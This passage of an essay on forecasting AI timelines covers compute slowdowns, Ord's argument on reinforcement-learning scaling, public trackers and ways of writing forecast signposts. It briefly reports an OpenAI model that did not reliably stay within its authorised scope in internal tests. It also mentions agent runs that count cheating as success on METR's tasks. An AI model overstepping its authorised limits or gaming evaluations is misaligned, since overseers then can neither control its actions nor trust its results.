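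When the forecast used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrived in 2033 instead of 2029, and the same horizon at 80% success was delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

Models have since improved faster than the trend behind those dates, so a late slowdown matters less. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2029. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents will already do year-long tasks at 80% success by then, so the slowdown won't delay that milestone. If they double every seven months, the slowdown will delay it from mid-2031 to the start of 2034.

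Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model also assumes compute is the only limit on algorithmic research, which rules out any speed-up from AI systems doing research. METR's finding that AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against this assumption, so the delays the model projects are probably too long.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) expects limits on AI's inputs to start to matter between 2028 and 2032. AI companies have grown partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other industries. At current growth rates, AI would use a huge fraction of all three by 2032. Money could run short too, since a single model might cost $1 trillion to train.

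### Ord's argument for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow sooner. His argument is about the two methods that drove the gains of 2025: reinforcement learning (RL) and giving models more computing power to answer a question (inference).

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the gains from RL and inference compute using OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one such step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

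Companies could scale up RL cheaply at first because they had spent so little on it. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. The remaining option is to scale inference, which companies have to pay for every time somebody uses the model.

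In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord guessed that RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. By his conversion, this hundredfold increase would help only as much as a tenfold increase in inference. He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He added that a test that ignores cost might not show the slowdown, because testers can keep paying for longer answers. Continued growth in METR's time horizons in 2027 would therefore contradict his prediction only if the cost per task also stayed reasonable.

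The best reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make use of longer answers, but argues that the expense is temporary. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 but 5 million that December, and cost about a third as much. A task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it could cost $500 two years later.

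Epoch AI also doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure, which comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. In one study of smaller models, a better RL method produced gains more than twice as steep as those from a standard method. If the slope for o1 doubled, the figure would fall from 10,000 to 100.

Later evidence has weakened the cost argument further. Wiblin relied on it in January but partly withdrew it in July, after Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks and found that successful AI runs cost about 3% as much as a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Ord had also written that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's figures for 2026 show otherwise, although he expected companies to return to it.

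Toby Ord's strongest argument is that spending cannot keep growing at its present rate. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year and better hardware by 1.4, so it would grow 4.2-fold a year even if spending stayed flat. If spending also grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, the increase is about 17-fold. Flat spending would therefore roughly halve the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and cut it further if running fewer experiments slows algorithmic progress. This is a good reason to expect slower progress once money or chips run short, but that looks more likely around 2030 than in 2027.

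Ord is less certain than his argument might suggest. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, which he defines as AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He also said he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

### Why forecasts moved later in 2025 and back in 2026

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, convinced many people that AGI was close. At the start of 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected it in July 2031. A year later, they expected it in November 2033.

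80,000 Hours attributes the change mainly to disappointment with how far reasoning training generalised. Teaching models to follow instructions had helped with almost everything users asked for, so people hoped that training them on mathematics and coding would too. But that training didn't make models much better at booking a flight or organising an event. A senior employee at an AI company said this had lengthened his timelines, because it ruled out one route to very rapid progress.

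More than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning models seemed to come from longer thinking, which companies couldn't keep extending so quickly. Models impressed people in demonstrations but changed few workplaces, and there was little visible progress on continual learning.

With a constant yearly chance of AGI, the median date would have moved 12 months later during 2025 even without bad news. The evidence therefore has to justify only the remaining 16 months of the 28-month shift.

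Opinion of AI agents reversed within weeks. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. By December, he was comparing their effect on programming to a magnitude-9 earthquake. The main cause was Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers found they could trust with sizeable projects. Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He attributes the change to errors on each step becoming rare enough for delegation to save time.

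An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. At 99%, it completes the task 37% of the time, and at 99.5%, 61%. Small, steady improvements can therefore take an agent from useless to useful in a few months.

Neither swing appears in the ECI, where GPT-5 was on trend and Opus 4.5 was below trend. Forecasters who moved their timelines later were right to give less weight to sudden, general gains from reasoning training. But they had little reason to treat unreliable agents as a sign of a slowdown. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, so we would expect agents to fail at most long projects that autumn whether progress was fast or slow.

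Forecasters who shortened their timelines in January had good evidence that useful agents had arrived ahead of schedule, but not yet that AI was improving faster. 80,000 Hours made this distinction in a February update, suggesting that models might just have become good enough to be useful. Strong evidence of faster progress at Anthropic came later in the year, so forecasters who made the full revision in January were right sooner than those who waited for it, but had weaker evidence.

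Greenblatt's revision is a better model because he identified which expectation had failed. In his post for Redwood Research, he wrote that he had expected agents' time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now appeared to be about 20 times as long.

By July, Wiblin had listed five developments that favoured earlier dates and one that favoured later dates, the trouble with messy tasks. He moved his AGI timeline about a year earlier, which seems proportionate to the evidence at that point.

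### Deliberate slowdowns

Progress can also slow because people choose to slow it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

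Pauses like these delay milestones without showing that the remaining problems are hard, but in the data they can look like a technical slowdown. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months and companies stop work for three months of a year. The horizon doubles 2.5 times instead of 3.3, so a forecaster who doesn't know about the pause will calculate a doubling time of 4.8 months. She should leave out the paused months when she estimates the underlying rate, then add any expected pauses to her calendar forecast.

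The AI Futures Project leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts because it considers this more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown is. Anyone who needs an actual date has to make that guess separately. Suppose a forecaster thinks an Automated Coder (AC) has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown and a 35% chance with one. If she thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her overall forecast is about 53%. If a new treaty raises that chance to 60%, her forecast falls to 45%, although she has learned nothing about how hard AC is to build.

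A pause may delay AI progress by less than the length of the pause, because chips can accumulate while training stops. Ord lists this among the ways a moratorium could backfire. Even with a long agreed slowdown, advanced AI might not be far off. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for such a slowdown, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

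It is not always clear whether a delay comes from choice or difficulty. A company that shelves a model because it exceeds its authority has chosen to wait, but has also failed to build a model it can trust. Halstead writes in the AI Futures Project's August update that problems with alignment and sound reasoning could become the main obstacle to AC. A company can't replace its engineers with an AI that ignores its limits. One shelved release followed by a fixed model is a short delay. If several companies kept shelving models for the same fault, despite wanting to release them, that would be evidence that AC will arrive later even if companies work at full speed.

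## Public trackers and what each one measures

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release from company statements and news reports. For many other indicators, they can use a public tracker, which is a page or survey updated with new measurements or forecasts. Several trackers use each other's data, so their charts are not all independent evidence.

The table describes the main ones. LEAP is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI).

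| Tracker | What goes in | Updates | Delay | Who checks it | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon page | Tests of public models on METR's tasks | Irregular | Weeks or longer; METR skips some releases | Outsiders, using METR's public code and data | Favours tasks with clear answers |
| Epoch AI's data pages | Test scores; estimates of computing power, electricity use and training costs | As data arrive | Usually weeks | Outsiders, using public data | Developers train for public tests and keep compute secret |
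| AI Futures Project's model site | The group's estimates, plus METR and Epoch AI data | Every three or four months | Some inputs were eight months old in August 2026 | Visitors, who can change the settings | A few like-minded forecasters choose the settings |
| Metaculus | Members' forecasts | Continuous | Little | Metaculus scores resolved questions, but AGI is unresolved | Members select themselves; criteria are easier than most AGI definitions |
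| FRI's expert panel (LEAP) | Experts' forecasts | In rounds | Weeks to months | FRI can score near-term questions | Depends on wording and choice of experts |
| Census Bureau business survey | Firms' reports of their own AI use | Every two weeks | Weeks | A government statistics agency runs it | Counts a tiny firm the same as a giant one |
| AI companies' reports on research acceleration | Usage logs, staff surveys, AI graders | Irregular | Three to five weeks at OpenAI | Usually nobody outside; METR once, at Anthropic | Companies choose what to publish |

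Four of the seven trackers changed in autumn 2026. METR, the Census Bureau and OpenAI revised their methods, and the AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone. A jump between September and December may therefore come from a new method, so forecasters should measure growth from the first reading after the change.

Popularity can also make a tracker less reliable. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons, which gives both companies a reason to train for tasks like METR's. Epoch AI has had a more direct conflict of interest. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI funded the development of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems found out only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

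### Events and opinions

METR's page, Epoch AI's test scores and the Census survey record events, such as a model passing a test or a firm using a tool. Metaculus, LEAP and the AI Futures site record what people expect to happen. The people making these forecasts also read METR's results, so anyone who updates on a METR result and then on the forecasts it changed has counted the result twice.

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. METR publishes a result with a likelihood ratio of 3, and she moves to 56%. Over the next week, Metaculus forecasters read the same result and also move from 30% to 56%. If she treats their change as new evidence with another ratio of 3, she counts the METR result twice and ends up at 79%.

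The trackers also share methods and people. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons in its model, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher published a simplified version of that model. The two organisations work one floor apart in Berkeley. Agreement between their forecasts is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

Opinion trackers are still useful to someone who doesn't have time to study a result, because she can adopt the crowd's forecast instead of making her own. They can also expose a mistake. If METR's result moves her forecast by 26 points and hardly changes anyone else's, she should ask whether the others already expected it. A large change in the crowd's forecast without any public news might mean that some forecasters have private information.

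Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. His own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while professional superforecasters underestimated progress the most. This is some evidence for favouring Metaculus on questions about the next year or two, but skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting AGI.

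### Combining forecasts

A combined forecast is hard to interpret if its parts refer to different milestones. Suppose one forecaster gives an Automated Coder (AC) a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and another gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 20% chance. Their average is 40%, which isn't a forecast for either milestone. It would be better to ask the first forecaster how likely TED-AI is by the end of 2030 if AC arrives by then. If he says 40%, his forecast for TED-AI is 24%, and the average for that milestone is 22%.

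A forecast for one milestone can limit the probability a forecaster should give to another. If any system that met her definition of AGI would also meet Metaculus's criteria, and she trusts its median of 2033, she should give her own milestone at most a 50% chance by then. This limit doesn't apply if her definition covers only cognitive work and the Metaculus question includes a robotics test, as some do, because an AI could meet her definition and still fail the test.

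The method of averaging also matters. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, leaves out its members' most extreme forecasts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If forecasts of 2%, 20% and 60% remain, this gives 16%, while an ordinary average gives 27%. In January 2023, the team's combined forecast implied a 28% chance by 2030 of what Sarma and colleagues describe as "AGI or transformative AI". AGI could arrive years before AI transformed the economy, so it is somewhat unclear what the forecast predicts.

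A combined figure can also move because the group's membership changed. Suppose five forecasters have medians of 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2050, so the group's median is 2034. If someone with a median of 2030 replaces the forecaster at 2050, the group's median moves to 2031, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only the people who answered both times avoids this problem. That comparison is easier with a fixed panel such as LEAP than with Metaculus, where anyone can join or stop forecasting.

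METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) remeasured only 14 of the 33 models in METR's earlier series. It left out some because they were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools, and others because they had been far behind the best models of their time. The new estimates for the 14 mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is good evidence that the two sets of tasks are comparable.

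The choice of models had a larger effect on the headline growth rate. After that update, *METR Time Horizons* reported tenfold growth per year, but most of the apparent speed-up from METR's earlier seven-month doubling time came from leaving out the older models.

Sarma and colleagues propose a dashboard that would combine existing data on compute with measures of how much AI research is done by AI systems, how companies' models perform on tests for dangerous abilities, and how widely firms use autonomous agents. It would be most useful if it displayed each measure separately, because a single index would hide, for example, that test scores had risen while the success rate on real work had stalled.

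### RAND's ratings

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six kinds of evidence about timelines, based on how consistent and independent each signal is. The ratings don't measure how well a signal predicts a particular date.

| Signal | Robustness | What it shows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | High | Physical resources available for training | Compute is necessary for capability but doesn't guarantee it |
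| Capital investment | High | Industry expects progress soon | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Direction of change across surveys, markets and models | Definitions vary, and participants aren't representative |
| Continued scaling laws | Medium | Whether more compute and data still improve models | New designs or training methods could break the pattern |
| Specific predicted dates | Low | Estimates from various methods | No track record; small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
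| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Expected effects on output and jobs | Disciplines disagree, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

The high rating for forecasts moving earlier is the hardest to defend, and a medium rating would be more reasonable. Surveys, markets and models all respond to the same growth in compute and investment, which the table already counts. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same errors.

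The low rating for specific dates seems right, and it applies to most of what opinion trackers publish. Sarma and colleagues discuss agents' abilities separately but don't rate them, so the table has no rating that applies to METR's time horizons.

### What public trackers miss

The largest gap in the public trackers is unreleased models. METR's page covers only public models, although its study of Anthropic found faster progress once it included internal ones. Company reports supply a little of the missing data. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 since late 2024. The difference equals about two months of extra progress each year, but the two figures cover different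 periods, so we can't tell from them how much the unreleased models contribute.

Training compute is nearly as hard to observe. In September, OpenAI reported that within a week of its August restrictions on GPT-6 Astra work, the compute going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Compute going to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, but an outsider would need the total itself to compare OpenAI with another company or estimate how fast its compute is growing.

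Companies also measure different things. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so his comparison of real work with test results uses little or no Anthropic data. OpenAI took a step towards a common standard by sorting its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to study to communicating the results. If other companies used the same list, outsiders could see whether agents at different companies struggle with the same kinds of work.

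OpenAI's new survey of its researchers, which asks a question much like the one that defines AC, deserves a regular place in these reports. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

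The trade was hypothetical, and "headcount" includes people who don't write software, so 40% doesn't mean OpenAI is 40% of the way to AC. But repeating the survey and asking only about software engineers would measure AC more directly than any task length or revenue figure. An answer near 100% would suggest AC was close.

### Proposals to make companies report

OpenAI says AI companies "should be required to track and publicly report indicators" of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. It promises to keep publishing its reports even without such a rule, within limits set by security and trade secrets. It also says the reports don't mean that it intends to pursue full self-improvement.

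OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), existing national AI safety institutes would help develop the standards, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI says it does not intend them as a system for licensing models, approving them, or requiring checks before release. Standards without those powers would be enough for forecasters, who need only the data.

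Sarma and colleagues give the main argument for a shared obligation, which is that a company publishing alone may help its competitors or attract regulators. They would accept voluntary commitments or agreements arranged by governments. They suggest recording how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last, how often the agents make errors, and which problems researchers delegate to them. They do not specify which indicators companies should have to publish or in how much detail.

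Companies would give forecasters most of the data they lack by publishing the date they first used each model internally, its training compute within a broad range, and their agents' success rate on a fixed sample of real tasks. Using ranges would protect some commercial secrets. Someone outside the company should check the figures, because a company that grades its own agents can change the result by changing the grader. One drawback of publication is that companies might start competing on the reported numbers, as they already do on METR's.

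### A set to check each quarter

A reader could follow AI progress reasonably well with six figures.

| What to check | Reason |
|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, on one set of tasks | It measures long tasks directly, and outsiders can check the analysis |
| Epoch AI's record ECI score, compared with a year earlier | It covers many companies and tests; the 3.5 points expected in a quarter are too close to the noise |
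| OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks, and on writing inference and serving code | It comes from real work, including the kind of software agents still do badly |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | It reflects what customers pay, and US securities law penalises false filings |
| The Census Bureau's figure for firms with at least 250 employees | These firms employ most American workers, and the Bureau has no stake in AI |
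| Metaculus's probability of AGI by a fixed date | It is a check on the reader's own conclusions, not another piece of evidence |

The success rate is a better guide to agents' ability than how much OpenAI's researchers use them. Infobae reports that agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October, but researchers can run more agents because they have more computing power or are less selective about what they try. Someone forecasting only AC can leave out the Census figure, which mostly lags that milestone.

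## Writing signposts before the evidence arrives

A reader writes a signpost before she knows a result, stating what would change her mind and by how much. Without signposts, she can check the same six figures every quarter and still decide what each one means after seeing it, so almost any result can seem to support the forecast she already held.

### Signposts in military planning

The term "signpost" comes from Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War was ending and current trends had become a poor guide to the future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps. Planners list the important assumptions behind a plan, then identify those that could fail within the period it covers. They define signposts for these assumptions, choose actions that might keep the assumptions true, and choose actions to prepare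 in case they fail. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail.

One of their examples is the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold up, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of the oil and gas market. Shell's planners thought a reforming Soviet government could end the limit, so they listed people who might lead the reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The limit still stood eight years later, though it looked likely to fall, so the appointment gave Shell plenty of warning.

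*Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book by Dewar with the same title, calls the assumptions on which a plan's success most depends "load-bearing". The assumptions to watch are both load-bearing and vulnerable. One such assumption behind an early Automated Coder (AC) date is that agents' progress on tests carries over to real work.

Dewar and colleagues found it hard to write unambiguous signposts. Participants in one Army workshop imagined the United Nations taking over from the United States as the world's policeman. Neither a single UN intervention nor interventions in three of the next four conflicts would have shown that this was happening. Despite a concerted effort, the participants found no single incident that would settle the question. The signpost "AI has begun to automate research" has the same problem. Dewar and colleagues also prefer signposts that are hard to fake.

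Sarma and colleagues warn against treating AI indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult tests, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that nobody can foresee the context in which a threshold will be crossed. This is a good objection to committing a government to a law in advance, but it matters less for a forecast, which a person can easily revise the next month.

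### A signpost written out in full

Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and wants to test whether agents are improving at real work.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help |
| Threshold | At least 47% |
| Date | The figure for April 2027, published by 30 June 2027 |
| Source | OpenAI's report on research acceleration, using its November 2026 method |
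| Fallback | If the method changes, OpenAI's figure under the old method; if there is none, the signpost is void |
| Forecast if reached | 67% |
| Forecast if missed | 36% |
| Forecast if void | 50% |

The threshold is halfway between the 54% expected by April if agents' time horizon on real work doubles every 3.6 months and the 40% expected if it doubles once a year.

She thinks the agents have a 60% chance of reaching 47% if AC is going to arrive by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance if it isn't. That makes the overall chance 45%. Bayes' rule gives the two forecasts in the table, and their weighted average has to equal her present forecast:

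0.45 × 67% + 0.55 × 36% ≈ 50%

Anyone who plans to update after a success but not after a miss fails this check, which follows from conservation of expected evidence. If she wanted to go up to 70% when the agents reached the threshold, she would have to go down to about 34% if they missed it.

In the void case, staying at 50% is right only if OpenAI is equally likely to stop publishing whether or not AC is close. If she expects the company to stop publishing when its agents do unusually well, a void result should raise her forecast, and the other two figures should be a little lower.

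A single threshold also exaggerates small differences, since a result of 46% would move her forecast to 36% and a result of 48% would move it to 67%. Using three bands reduces this problem. She might think a result below 42% has a 20% chance if AC is coming by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance if it isn't. Those chances might be 35% and 30% for a result between 42% and 52%, and 45% and 20% for anything higher. Her forecasts for the three bands would then be 29%, 54% and 69%, which still average to 50% when weighted by how likely each band is.

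### Finding questions worth asking

Dewar and colleagues identified possible changes for the Army to plan for by asking 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army's role should now be. The exercise keeps people from focusing on this month's news. Someone waking in 2035 who wanted to know whether AC had arrived would probably ask whether AI companies still employed programmers before asking about any benchmark.

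The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried a more quantitative approach. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions in which earlier events change the probability of a final outcome. To build a tree for AC, an expert would name an earlier event that would change her forecast, then give one forecast if it happens and another if it doesn't. She would then look for the next informative event on each branch. If OpenAI's agents reach 47%, for example, she might next want to know whether they have also improved at writing serving code.

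Value of information measures how much the answer to a question is likely to improve a forecast. A simple version is the average amount by which the answer would reduce *p*(1 − *p*), the measure of uncertainty from the test for excessive updating. The table shows this reduction for a forecaster who starts at 50%, using invented probabilities for the last two questions.

| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Uncertainty removed |
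|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do OpenAI's agents reach 47% by April 2027? | 45% | 67% | 36% | 9% |
| Does a leading lab replace a whole engineering department with AI by mid-2027? | 2% | 90% | 49% | 1.3% |
| Does the next flagship model beat the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)? | 95% | 51% | 30% | 0.8% |

The second event would be by far the most dramatic, but it is so unlikely that she would learn little by waiting for it. The best questions are those whose answers are uncertain and where either answer would substantially change her beliefs.

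FRI's study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled general forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus then opened the four most informative earlier questions to the public and asked for forecasts of the final outcome given each possible answer.

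FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that no single list of questions will serve everybody. People worried about AI risk would learn most from questions about alignment research, and sceptics from questions about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often discuss, would not have changed either group's views much.

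Those findings concern catastrophe. Capabilities should matter more to a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, but the same division could easily arise there. METR's time horizons won't persuade someone who doubts that tests resemble work, so each side should name the results that would change its mind. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions that give early signs of which future is emerging. A cluster protects against one misleading result if the forecaster allows for the overlap between its questions.

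### Working backwards from a claim

Signposts can also come from someone else's prediction. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked what would have to happen during 2026 for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 to come true. He thought the prediction had about a 6% chance of being right.

He began by making the claim testable. He took powerful AI to mean AI that could automate AI research almost completely, do nearly all the remote research work at most scientific organisations, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be wrong. Anthropic's statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he also had to guess how confident it was, and he settled on about 50%.

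He then assumed that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027 and borrowed the sequence of events from *AI 2027*. He estimated that AI in October 2025 was at the level expected for June 2025 in that scenario, 27 months before powerful AI. His own date left only 17 months, so he compressed the sequence to about 60% of its length. The table compares his waypoints with the closest evidence from earlier sections.

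| Date | What Anthropic's path required | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; agents complete most day-long tasks | OpenAI's agents complete 13% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; agents complete most two-week tasks | METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol run from 11 to 71 hours, leaving out those that count cheating as success |
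| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast; agents complete most tasks of many months | OpenAI's agents complete 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks in October |
| December 2026 | AI automates research engineering almost completely | Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant in October |

In the comments on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt added that this path needed time horizons to double in less than a month, while he expected doubling to take 5.5 months.

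The March waypoint shows why a signpost needs a named source. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% horizons to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks. That would reduce Claude Mythos Preview's horizon from at least 16 hours to at least eight, and AI would have reached the waypoint only slightly late. But OpenAI's records of real work suggest that AI was still far from it. By September the choice of source hardly mattered, because even a 71-hour horizon, when halved, is shorter than one working week.

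Greenblatt also wrote down how he would update his forecasts. If progress matched the path through June, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15% and bring his median for full automation of AI research forward to around mid-2029. If 2026 went as he expected, with agents doing nearly day-long tasks by December and engineers working 1.75 times as fast, he would shift his timelines slightly later. These two updates are consistent because a likely small shift later can balance an unlikely large shift earlier.

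The outcome fell between the two. The trend he used projected that METR's 50% horizon would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached it that spring, but progress was still far too slow for Anthropic's path. He had said only that in this case he would move his timeline earlier, and that spring he roughly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The direction matched his plan, but he hadn't said how far he would move, so nobody can check whether he moved as much as he had intended.

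### Publishing numbers for the year ahead

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the end-of-year values of several existing measures, giving percentiles for most of them. She published the forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and the EA Forum republished the post.

| Measure | Level when she wrote | Median | 20th to 80th percentile | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | At least 16 hours in spring |
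| Record ECI score | 154 | 169 | None given | 167 in September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | Over $121 billion by October, without xAI |

Revenue passed Cotra's median at least two months early but stayed well inside her range. The ECI was almost exactly on course. The time horizon is harder to judge. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models in autumn would put it well above her median, but METR's older tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. Cotra knew that METR was working on new tasks that would change the measure somewhat, but she didn't say how to convert between the two sets, so a fallback would have helped.

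She also listed five tasks that AI probably still wouldn't manage by the end of the year, and expected to be right about four. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. If any of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts meets that standard, she was wrong about that task. She gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Nothing METR reported from Anthropic in October suggests that AI was close to this.

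Her review of the previous year's forecasts shows why starting values need checking. She had predicted that AI revenue would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. A friend who looked into the starting figure thought it should have been about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth rate to that figure gives $24 billion, so the wrong baseline would account for about half of the error.

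Numbers like these make a forecaster accountable, and the percentiles show which results should surprise her. They are not yet signposts, because Cotra didn't say how each outcome would change her timeline. If revenue finishes above her median, readers can't tell from the post whether Cotra should now expect AC a month sooner or a year sooner. She could have answered that by adding a column with the probability of AC by a fixed date if each measure ends above or below its range.

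### Measuring reality against a scenario

The AI Futures Project uses all of *AI 2027* as a set of signposts. It compares events with the scenario's predictions and estimates how fast reality is moving relative to the story. The simplest way to do this for one measure is:

pace = time the scenario took to reach today's value ÷ time reality took

If a measure takes 16 months to reach a value that the scenario reached in 12, its pace is 75%. In August 2026, the group estimated the overall pace at roughly 70–90%. It calculated that AC would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75%, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates fit a scenario in which AC arrives about 20 months after the April 2025 publication. On that timeline, AC would arrive in early 2027 at a 90% pace and in late summer 2027 at 70%.

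The group acknowledges that the result depends on which measures it includes and how it combines them. Suppose coding uplift has a pace of 40%, while three other measures have paces of 80%, 90% and 110%. Four reasonable methods give quite different dates from these figures.

| Method | Overall pace | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three measures other than uplift | 93% | January 2027 |
| Take the median of all four | 85% | March 2027 |
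| Average all four | 80% | May 2027 |
| Project a date from each measure, then average the dates | 69% | August 2027 |

These invented figures produce about the same spread as the group's published range, so the choice of method could account for most of that range. Uplift deserves more weight in forecasting AC than a measure such as public interest in AI, which was the scenario's largest numerical miss, and giving uplift more weight makes the forecast later.

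Pace is also hardest to define for uplift. The group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. Greenblatt made a similar correction in his Redwood Research post, putting the speed-up in October 2025 at 1.1x or less, compared with about 1.25x in the scenario. Actual uplift therefore started below the scenario's level, so its pace looks slow even if it has since grown as fast as predicted.

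For the August grading, the group also dropped predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Its earlier grading had put the pace at about 65%, and part of the apparent acceleration since then may come from scoring different predictions. Grading the same list both times would show how much.

Some predictions can't be scored by pace because they describe events that either happen or don't. The scenario had China merging its leading AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power by mid-2026, and the group thinks this probably hasn't happened. The average leaves out such misses, so a scenario could get several of these events wrong and still score high.

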